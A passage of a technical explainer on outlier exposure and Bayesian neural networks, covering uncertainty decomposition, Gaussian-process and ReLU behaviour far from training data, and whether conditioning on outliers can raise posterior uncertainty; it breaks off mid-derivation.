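# Outlier exposure in Bayesian neural networks: should posterior uncertainty rise on outliers, and how can a model condition on them?

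## What are outlier exposure and Bayesian uncertainty, and why do they not fit together easily?

Outlier exposure trains classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes, to give non-committal answers on inputs that belong to none of those classes. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (Wang and Aitchison, 2021) gives the example of a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs and is shown a radio. Neither class is correct, but the network still has to output a probability for each. An output of 50% each would be a useful warning, but in practice the output is often lopsided, such as 99% cat. Outlier exposure adds a large collection of images that show neither animal to the training set and penalizes confident answers on them.

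Bayesian neural networks address the same problem by keeping a distribution over networks that fit the training data and treating disagreement among their predictions as a warning. Outlier exposure works well for ordinary networks, but it has proved awkward to add to Bayesian ones because of the way Bayesian inference uses data.

In this literature, an input is an outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it does not come from the distribution that produced the labelled training data. Some outliers, unlike the radio, still have a correct label. For example, a crayon drawing of a cat is an outlier for a network trained on photographs, but "cat" is still the correct label.

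### From scores to a distribution over networks

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3 for cat and 1 for dog give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The probabilities sum to one for every input, so a two-class network cannot output "neither". Training also gives it no incentive to detect that a radio is unusual, since it learns the features that separate cats from dogs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an airplane with some of those features can get a confident label even though it looks like neither animal.

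Ordinary training looks for one good setting of the network's weights, written $\theta$. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a probability distribution over weights that expresses which networks are plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

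$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)$$

Ordinary training has a place in this picture. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe it as the search for the single most probable $\theta$, where a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. The Bayesian prediction for a new input $x$ instead averages over all the networks, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

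$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, so everyone approximates the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around one trained network. Variational inference picks the closest match from a simple family of distributions. Monte Carlo methods draw sample networks from the posterior by a long random walk. Deep ensembles train several networks, commonly five, from different random starts and average their outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that the usual variational approximations stay near one solution and so understate how much the possible networks disagree, while Monte Carlo sampling is more faithful but requires much more computation. A Bayesian neural network may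 therefore perform badly because of the approximation rather than because of Bayesian inference itself.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. For probabilities $p_k$ it equals $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is zero bits for a certain answer and one bit for a 50/50 answer between two classes. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split it like this:

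$$\underbrace{H\big[p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big]}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x, \mathcal{D})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. It is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the weights were known exactly. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree.

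| Network A (cat/dog) | Network B (cat/dog) | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 50/50 | 1.00 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 bit | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The averaged prediction is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart. In the top row, both networks give the two labels equal probability. In the bottom row, each network is nearly sure of a different animal. The middle row shows a known weakness of mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The two networks favour different animals, but the epistemic part is almost zero because mutual information stays low when the conflicting predictions are uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this criticism to Wimmer and colleagues.

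Using only a few networks introduces a further distortion. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that with $N$ networks and $C$ classes the epistemic part cannot exceed $\log \min(C, N)$. With five networks and a thousand classes, epistemic uncertainty is therefore at most 2.3 bits, while total uncertainty can reach almost 10. The two parts also cannot vary independently. For example, if two networks are each completely certain, their epistemic uncertainty is zero bits if they agree and one bit if they disagree.

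Depeweg and colleagues note that the epistemic part also equals the amount one expects to learn about the weights from being told the label of $x$. People therefore often call epistemic uncertainty reducible, meaning that it goes away with more data, but for outliers this depends on which data are added. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case with a hidden fair coin and two input regions. Labels in the first region are random and unrelated to the coin, while every label in the second is the result of the coin flip. If all the training data come from the first region, the network has one bit of uncertainty about the second, all of it epistemic. More data from the first region would not reduce this uncertainty, but one label from the second would remove it completely. Outliers mostly lie in regions like the second, where there are no training data.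 The radio has no true label to collect, so even this remedy is unavailable.

### The exposure loss, and how to score a detector

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the method its name and its usual form. For a classifier with $K$ classes, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

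The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the correct label. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's prediction on an outlier $x'$. It is smallest when all classes get equal probability and grows without limit as the prediction approaches certainty. In the radio example, it is one bit at 50/50 and 3.3 bits at 99/1. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned it on validation outliers so that classification accuracy hardly changed, and used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

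Hendrycks and colleagues took the uniform target from Lee and colleagues, who had applied it to synthetic images from a generative network. They found that real, varied images also work, even when they differ from the outliers that appear later. These training images are proxy outliers, used in place of the unknown ones.

Testing this requires a score that ranks inputs by how suspicious they are. Hendrycks and colleagues used the highest class probability, treating lower values as more suspicious. Two numbers summarise how well the ranking works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores as more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the false positive rate, or the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as outliers, when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

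Hendrycks and colleagues use this convention, as do Wang and Aitchison, with outliers as the positive class. Li and colleagues instead treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of outliers that are also accepted. The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector. Suppose a detector ranks 94% of outliers above every ordinary input and the other 6% below every one. Its AUROC is 0.94 under both conventions, but its FPR95 is 100% under the first and 6% under the second. The first value is 100% because the detector can't catch 95% of outliers without flagging every ordinary input.

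Outlier exposure greatly improved detection in the original experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, then fine-tuned them for ten epochs with images scraped from the web as proxy outliers. On kinds of outlier not used in training, average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 and FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.879 and FPR95 fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. The improvement depends on the choice of proxy, though. When the proxies were images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.

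The method is still in regular use. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) evaluates it alongside other methods for classifying plant diseases, using the 2018 form with the uniform target. *AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target flattens the differences between classes more than detection needs, and replaces it with the network's own predictions, softened by a temperature setting.

### Where Bayes' rule gets in the way

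Kristiadi and colleagues suspected that Bayesian networks lag behind ordinary ones at detecting outliers because the ordinary ones are trained on outliers. This suggests training Bayesian networks on outliers too.

Bayes' rule lets data in only through the likelihood, and for a classifier the likelihood of an example is $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, the probability of its label. The radio has no label. The standard treatment of a missing label is to sum over everything it might have been, and here the sum is

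$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y = k \mid x', \theta) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Every network, confident or not, explains the unlabelled radio equally well. The posterior gets multiplied by one and stays exactly where it was, and a million radios would leave it there too. (This holds as long as the model describes labels given images and does not try to describe the images themselves, which is how nearly all classifiers work.)

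One could instead add the negative of the exposure loss to the log posterior. This works for a single network, since training only needs something to minimise, but a factor in Bayes' rule has to be the probability of some observation. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their outlier term because it makes predictions flat, and did not derive it from a possible observation. Wang and Aitchison state that the objectives used for outlier exposure cannot be interpreted as log-likelihoods, though Kristiadi and colleagues, working at the same time, found a way to interpret this one as a log-likelihood using an admittedly heuristic choice of labels.

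In ordinary training, the weight $\lambda$ is just another setting to tune, but in a posterior, doubling it has the same effect as counting every outlier twice. So $\lambda$ determines how much evidence the outliers provide, and it is hard to say how much they should provide without specifying what they are evidence of.

The exposure loss also penalises confident networks even when they disagree with each other. Suppose that the input in the table is the radio. The pair of networks that output 99/1 and 1/99 have an average prediction of 50/50, which is what outlier exposure aims for, and nearly all of their uncertainty is epistemic. But the loss applies to each network separately, so each has a loss of 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for each network in the pair that both output 50/50. If applied to every network in a posterior, the loss would favour the top row of the table over the bottom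 row. It would produce uncertainty on outliers by removing the disagreement that a Bayesian network is supposed to use to detect them.

### Possible, and desirable?

Wang and Aitchison were unsure whether it is "possible or desirable" to increase epistemic uncertainty at outliers.

Raising uncertainty by conditioning on outliers may not be possible, because data usually narrow the posterior, provably so on average, and networks drawn from a narrower posterior agree more. If we condition on an outlier such as a radio to make the networks disagree about radios, that observation must have the opposite of the usual effect.

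To judge what is desirable, Wang and Aitchison consider what a person would do if asked whether a radio is a cat or a dog and made to answer. The question makes no sense, so the person can only pick at random, even though they know how cat-like the radio is. Randomness in the label that would persist under perfect knowledge is aleatoric uncertainty, so on this account the networks ought to agree on 50/50. Wang and Aitchison then build a likelihood for outliers from a model of how human labellers behave.

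Much Bayesian work takes the opposite view. In an influential 2017 paper, Kendall and Gal held that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not, and several later detection methods deliberately leave out the aleatoric part. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) criticize both views. They call Kendall and Gal's statement misleading, and they list Wang and Aitchison among those who make "tenuous assumptions" about how uncertainty will divide on unseen data. They argue more generally that the formula splits up a model's own beliefs, which may not match the process that produces the labels. That seems right, and it weakens any argument that infers a trained network's aleatoric uncertainty on a radio directly from how people would label one. It is a weaker objection to the claim about what the network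 should output.

The radio argument also covers only outliers that have no correct label. The crayon cat has one, and the networks could learn it from a few labelled drawings, so disagreement among them seems like the proper response. The exposure loss instead trains a network to predict 50/50 on everything in the outlier set, including any drawings. Results from Li and colleagues fit this worry. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, then tested both on inputs whose appearance had changed but whose labels had not. Exposure cut accuracy on those inputs by more than 10%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, where Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a negligible effect. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training itself, which pushes the network to be uncertain about labels across a large and varied set of images.

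## Does a Bayesian network become uncertain on outliers without seeing any?

If a Bayesian network became uncertain on outliers by itself, it would have a clear advantage over outlier exposure, because nobody would have to choose proxy outliers or find a likelihood for them. We might expect this uncertainty because every network with high posterior probability has to fit the training data, so these networks make similar predictions near the data but need not agree elsewhere. For example, if photographs of pets don't determine how a network responds to radios, then networks drawn from the posterior should give a radio conflicting labels.

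In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) test whether this disagreement appears in models simple enough for exact Bayesian inference. They count an input as an outlier if it is improbable under the distribution of the training inputs or falls outside it. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore identify outliers only if it rises where the density of training inputs falls.

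### A model in which it works

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and so determines which functions are plausible before any data arrive. The RBF (radial basis function) kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

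Function values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, while values several length scales $l$ apart are almost independent. After $n$ training examples, the posterior variance of the function at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i)$$

The term $k(x_*, x_*)$ is the prior variance, which equals 1 everywhere for this kernel. The sum is the amount by which the data reduce it. Each training input $x_i$ contributes a Gaussian bump centred on $x_i$, with a weight $\beta_i$ that depends on $x_*$ and the other training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning note that this resembles kernel density estimation, which estimates a probability density by placing a bump on every observed point and adding them up. The posterior variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training inputs.

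D'Angelo and Henning used a noise variance of 0.02. With that noise, a length scale of 1 and a single training point, the posterior variance is 0.02 at the point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and above 0.999 at a distance of 3. When they took training points from two concentric rings, the model was uncertain both in the gap between the rings and in the empty centre. People hope that Bayesian networks will behave this way.

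The result carries over to some neural networks. As the hidden layers of a Bayesian network get wider, its prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process if the prior variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the width. The kernel depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied between layers. A cosine activation gives a kernel close to the RBF kernel. Most practical networks instead use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

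### Confidence far from the data

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if we multiply an image by a larger and larger number $\delta$, the input eventually stays within one linear piece and the logits grow linearly with $\delta$. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier therefore approaches 100% in almost every direction.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a Gaussian distribution over the weights prevents this in two-class networks. It is enough to use one for the last layer, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and to treat the earlier layers as a fixed function that turns an input into features $\phi$. The probability of one class is then approximately the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of

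$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, \phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

The numerator is the average network's logit, and $\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ is the variance of the logit across networks. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to $\delta$, so the numerator and the square root do too. Their ratio levels off at a value no larger than $\lVert\mu\rVert / \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

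This keeps confidence below 100% but need not bring it down to 50%. If $\lVert\mu\rVert = 2$, the upper limit is 96% when $\lambda_{\min} = 1$ and 69% when $\lambda_{\min} = 16$. The proof works for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it approximates a posterior.

The Laplace approximation had a large effect far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues tested it on a network that separated two CIFAR-10 classes, with noise images multiplied by 100 as outliers. It raised the AUROC for detecting the noise from 0.113 to 0.995 and lowered average confidence on it from 98.9% to 50.6%. But no real image has such pixel values, and when the network separated all ten classes and the outliers were photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The theorem covers only two classes, and the last-layer method failed on one ten-class problem even far from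 the data. With that method, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits was 99.9% confident on scaled noise, while one of the approximations that covered all layers detected the noise well.

These networks had also seen outliers in a limited sense, because Kristiadi and colleagues used images of random noise to choose the prior variance. Raising the variance lowers confidence everywhere, including on ordinary inputs, so they chose the value that best combined accurate predictions on validation data with high entropy on the noise images. They credit outlier exposure as an inspiration for this approach.

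Unlike the Gaussian, an ensemble of ReLU networks can remain confident on outliers. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes an ensemble trained on a function of the distance from the origin and tested at distances outside the training range. All its members extrapolated in straight lines in the same direction, so they agreed closely while making large errors.

### Why there is no general link

D'Angelo and Henning argue that Bayesian inference and outlier detection have no intrinsic connection. They start with a thought experiment in which a model contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, that differ at every input, and $g$ generated the data. Enough data from any small region will identify $g$, which removes epistemic uncertainty everywhere, even in regions with no training data.

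For instance, let $g$ give one label a probability of 80% at every input and let $h$ give it 20%. If eight of ten training examples have that label, the odds in favour of $g$ are 4,096 to 1. The inference is correct, but its uncertainty does not indicate which inputs are unusual.

How much uncertainty a neural network keeps on outliers depends on how strongly its prior ties the function's values in one place to its values elsewhere. The RBF kernel makes distant values almost independent, whereas the two-function model ties every value to every other. Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but this flexibility alone does not guarantee that they keep more uncertainty.

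For wide ReLU networks, the comparison with density estimation fails in two ways. One is that the prior variance is no longer constant. With a single hidden layer, weight and bias variances $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and $d$ input dimensions, the formula for the kernel gives

$$k(x,x) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d}\right)$$

In two dimensions with both variances equal to 1, the prior variance is 1.5 at the origin and 9.5 at the point (4, 4). The model is thus more uncertain about inputs with large values before it has any data. The covariance between two inputs also fails to fall steadily with the distance between them, so a training point does not reduce uncertainty mainly for nearby inputs. In the experiment with two rings, ReLU networks were confident in the empty centre.

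D'Angelo and Henning sampled the posterior of finite-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which many researchers treat as the closest available substitute for the exact posterior. On the same small problems, networks of moderate width had nearly the same pattern of uncertainty as the corresponding Gaussian processes. The pattern also appeared in a classification version of the task, where ReLU networks agreed in regions without data. A poor approximation is therefore unlikely to be the cause of these failures.

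The prior over weights also affects uncertainty away from the data. In a one-dimensional regression, two priors for the same network both gave a good fit but very different uncertainty there. One could try to choose a prior with the desired behaviour, but the available methods need a set of inputs on which to impose it, and D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on outliers.

### Digits and clothes

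Nobody can inspect the whole input space of images, so D'Angelo and Henning compared the uncertainty of individual images. They divided MNIST into five tasks with two digits each and trained exact Gaussian processes on 1,000 images per task, treating the two labels as the numbers −1 and 1. With the ReLU kernel, one picture from FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images in the same format, had much lower uncertainty than one of the test digits. They also searched two-dimensional slices of the image space for the points of lowest uncertainty, and the images at those points hardly looked like digits.

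The two images were an extreme pair, however: the most certain piece of clothing and the least certain digit. The averages look quite different.

| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits as outliers | AUROC, clothing as outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.4% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
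| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel detected clothing almost perfectly, slightly better than the RBF kernel. This weakens the practical case against ReLU networks, but it doesn't support the theoretical case for Bayesian detection, because the RBF kernel is better justified and still had no advantage. D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's result to the way it measures distance, pixel by pixel. Some outliers are closer to the training images than some test digits are, so no length scale completely separates outliers from test digits.

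In a shorter version of the same work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that the computation required limited their experiments to low-dimensional problems. Together, the two papers show that exact inference does not guarantee outlier detection, but not that it usually fails on images.

### When better knowledge removes the warning

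D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with high uncertainty on outliers. Their example is a noisy sine wave with 35 training points between 0 and 12.5. They fitted it with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel, whose prior correctly allows only functions that repeat.

The periodic model had a lower average squared error on held-out data than the RBF model (0.014 against 0.029), although the two models' ranges across runs overlapped. Its log marginal likelihood, a common criterion for choosing between Bayesian models, was also higher (−23.5 against −27.6). But the RBF model became uncertain as soon as the data ended, while the periodic model's uncertainty stayed low far outside the training range, because its functions must repeat and a few cycles are enough to determine their values everywhere.

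A PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee on a model's error on new data, helps to explain the conflict. For a posterior $q$, a prior $p$ and $N$ training examples, the bound is lowest when

$$N\beta\, R_{\mathcal D}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

is as small as possible. Here $R_{\mathcal D}(q)$ is the average training loss, $\beta$ is a constant, and the KL divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. A prior that already concentrates on suitable functions needs to move less. High uncertainty on outliers, by contrast, calls for a prior that includes many functions with different behaviour away from the data.

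The periodic model's confidence outside the training range is a problem if a warning is meant to flag unusual inputs, but not necessarily if it is meant to flag wrong predictions. If the wave continues beyond the training range, the confident predictions there are correct, and a warning would only cause someone to discard them. The crayon cat is similar, since it is unusual but still has a correct label. If the wave stops at 12.5, the same confidence is a serious error, and no data from inside the range could reveal it.

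### What more training data does

In a related objection, Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited ordinary training data, the posterior shrinks to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Outliers would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty can't measure whether an input is an outlier.

They illustrate this with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation to the posterior over that layer's weights. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and outlier detection worsened, approaching the performance of a network that uses only the single best setting of the weights. They scored each image by the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, which reflects total rather than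 epistemic uncertainty.

The formula for $z(x)$ above shows how this can happen in the simpler case of two classes. Suppose an outlier's logit has mean 3 and variance 20 across networks. The model's confidence is then 73%. If ten times as much data cuts the variance to 2 but leaves the mean unchanged, confidence rises to 90%, and with no variance left it is 95%. Confidence rises here only because the networks disagree less about the outlier.

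Data reduce the variance only in the directions that the training features cover, but many outliers have features in those directions too. In another test by Li and colleagues, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. Learning more about how to classify cats would make such a model more certain about dogs as well.

The general argument is less secure than the example because it depends on ordinary data eventually determining every weight that matters, as they can in a small last layer. In the Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, the variance far from the training region stays at its prior value, however much data that region contains. Young's hidden-coin example has the same structure. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the training distribution may remain even with infinite data. Whether a large network behaves more like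 the last-layer classifier or the RBF model depends on its architecture and prior.

Detection also depends on how uncertainty on outliers compares with uncertainty on ordinary inputs. More training data lowers both, and the AUROC can rise if uncertainty falls faster on ordinary inputs. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports such a case. As the training set grew, the epistemic uncertainty of ordinary images separated more clearly from that of ImageNet photographs and noise-corrupted images, and prediction error fell.

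### Small training sets

If epistemic uncertainty is most useful when data are scarce, Bayesian networks should do best with small training sets. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* by comparing an ordinary network with a variational Bayesian one of the same architecture, using training sets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST images. The detection figures below are AUROCs averaged over four outlier datasets: clothing, two sets of handwritten characters, and letters in various fonts.

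| Training images | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, total uncertainty | Bayesian, epistemic uncertainty | Accuracy, ordinary / Bayesian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.858 | 0.867 | 84.2% / 92.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 88.3% / 95.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 97.0% / 97.9% |

The Bayesian network detected outliers better at every training set size. Its lead in total uncertainty shrank from 0.39 to 0.16 as the data increased, which fits the prediction that the two kinds of network converge. But its own detection improved, which is not what one would expect from Li and colleagues' work. Part of the lead probably comes from the Bayesian network being the better classifier, especially with 500 images. The posterior was also sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives, because Raina and Schmah reduced the weight of the prior term in the training objective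 to a tenth.

Results on CIFAR-10 were less favourable. With 5,000 training images and a prior centred on weights from ImageNet, total uncertainty gave an average AUROC of 0.912, hardly better than the 0.905 of an ordinary network. Epistemic uncertainty alone gave only 0.687. Raina and Schmah suspect that the simple Gaussian prior caused the weaker results, though they did not test other priors on this task. Their best average scores on both datasets came from the networks' averaged logits, which do not directly measure disagreement between the networks.

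### Larger networks and better posteriors

Other recent results also vary with the approximation. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information, the standard epistemic measure, to detect three kinds of outlier. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.87 for ensembles, a Laplace approximation and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Mutual information beat two other measures of disagreement in every case. The comparison covered only epistemic measures, so we can't conclude from it whether they detect outliers better than total uncertainty does.

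*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) reports much weaker detection, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.64 for four variational networks and 0.66 for a deep ensemble. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that ensembles of Bayesian networks detect outliers better than ensembles of ordinary ones. With 10 or 20 members, however, they made worse predictions on ordinary data, and the best approximation depended on the dataset and the model.

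With some approximate posteriors, epistemic uncertainty falls when it should rise. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models and sometimes when there was little training data. It should have risen in both cases, because a larger model leaves more possibilities open and a smaller dataset rules out fewer of them.

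An approximation that detects outliers badly might still represent the posterior faithfully. D'Angelo and Henning point out that a detection benchmark can't be used to judge an approximation unless one knows how well the exact posterior would do.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) comes closest to answering this question for a realistic image network. It applied HMC to a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. The posterior detected both house numbers and CIFAR-100 images as outliers better than deep ensembles did. This is good evidence that, with a common architecture and prior, a nearly exact posterior holds useful information about outliers that were not in its training data. The same posterior was less accurate than deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, blur and similar effects, whose labels were still correct.

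## Can learning from an outlier raise posterior uncertainty there, and should it?

Data usually narrow the posterior, so conditioning a Bayesian network on outliers such as radios may not make it less confident about them. Wang and Aitchison question whether conditioning can raise epistemic uncertainty, but don't prove anything about it. The derivations below are standard results in probability theory.

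An unlabelled radio leaves the posterior unchanged, so suppose for now that somebody gives the outliers labels, however arbitrary.

### Gaussian processes never become less certain

The simplest case is Gaussian process regression with a fixed kernel. Let $f_*$ be the function's value at an input $x_*$, and let $y$ be an observation at an input $x'$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Both have mean zero under the prior, and they are jointly Gaussian with covariance $k(x_*, x')$. Subtract from $f_*$ its best linear prediction from $y$:

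$$r = f_* - \frac{k(x_*, x')}{k(x', x') + \sigma^2}\, y$$

The remainder $r$ has zero covariance with $y$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Learning $y$ therefore shifts $f_*$ by a known amount and leaves the spread of $r$ as it was. So the posterior variance of $f_*$ is the variance of $r$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(f_* \mid y) = k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x')^2}{k(x', x') + \sigma^2}$$

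The last term is a square divided by a positive number, so subtracting it cannot raise the variance. With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, an observation at $x_*$ itself reduces the variance to $1 - 1/1.25 = 0.2$. An observation at another input, where the function's value has a correlation of 0.5 with $f_*$, reduces it to 0.8 instead.

The formula does not contain $y$, so an observed value of 50 leaves the same variance as a value of 0, even though 50 is extremely unlikely under this prior. TU Berlin's *Conditional Variance and the Law of Total Variance* calls this a special property of Gaussians, and Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, call it "somewhat disappointing". The same holds for further observations, with the current posterior covariance in place of the kernel. A very wide regression network with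 fixed prior variances behaves like a Gaussian process, so no target value for an outlier could make it less certain about anything.

### What holds on average

In other models the posterior variance can depend on what we observe, but on average it still cannot rise. Let $f$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the logit for a radio, and let $Z$ be an observation still to come. The deviation of $f$ from its mean has two parts: the deviation of $f$ from its mean given $Z$, and the deviation of that conditional mean from the overall mean. For each value of $Z$ the first part averages to zero, so when we square the sum and average it, the cross term vanishes. This gives the law of total variance:

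$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid Z)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid Z]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average variance after the observation. The second term cannot be negative, so this average is at most the current variance.

Entropy behaves in the same way. The average drop in the entropy of the weights is their mutual information with the observation:

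$$H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(\theta \mid Z)\big] = I(\theta; Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\theta, Z)}{p(\theta)\,p(Z)}\right] \ge 0$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. The average log of the inverse ratio is at most the log of that ratio's average, which is at most $\log 1 = 0$.

Epistemic uncertainty at a particular input is the mutual information between the weights and that input's label $y_*$, which neither result addresses yet. Once we know the weights of a Bayesian network, another training label gives no further information about $y_*$, so the aleatoric part stays the same on average. Total uncertainty falls on average by $I(y_*; Z)$, and epistemic uncertainty therefore falls on average by the same amount.

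Young proves a more general identity, in which the expected fall in epistemic uncertainty can be negative. For a hidden quantity $J$, the fall equals $I(J; Z) - I(J; Z \mid y_*)$. Suppose $J$ and $y_*$ are independent fair bits and $Z$ indicates whether they differ. $J$ alone carries no information about $y_*$, but it determines $y_*$ once $Z is known. In another of Young's examples, $J$ is the choice between two Gaussian process kernels that differ only outside the training range. As the number of training points grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the range rose from 0.017 to 0.021 bits. In both examples, $Z$ and $y_*$ remain dependent even when $J$ is known. In a Bayesian neural network, the labels are independent given the weights, so epistemic uncertainty does fall on average.

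### Surprising labels

A result that holds on average can fail in individual cases. Suppose the networks in the posterior give different probabilities $q$ to "cat" for a radio, and that $q$ has a Beta$(a, b)$ distribution. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$ and its variance is $ab/\big((a+b)^2(a+b+1)\big)$. Each cat label adds 1 to $a$, and each dog label adds 1 to $b$. If $q$ starts with a Beta(9, 1) distribution, the model initially gives a cat label a probability of 90%.

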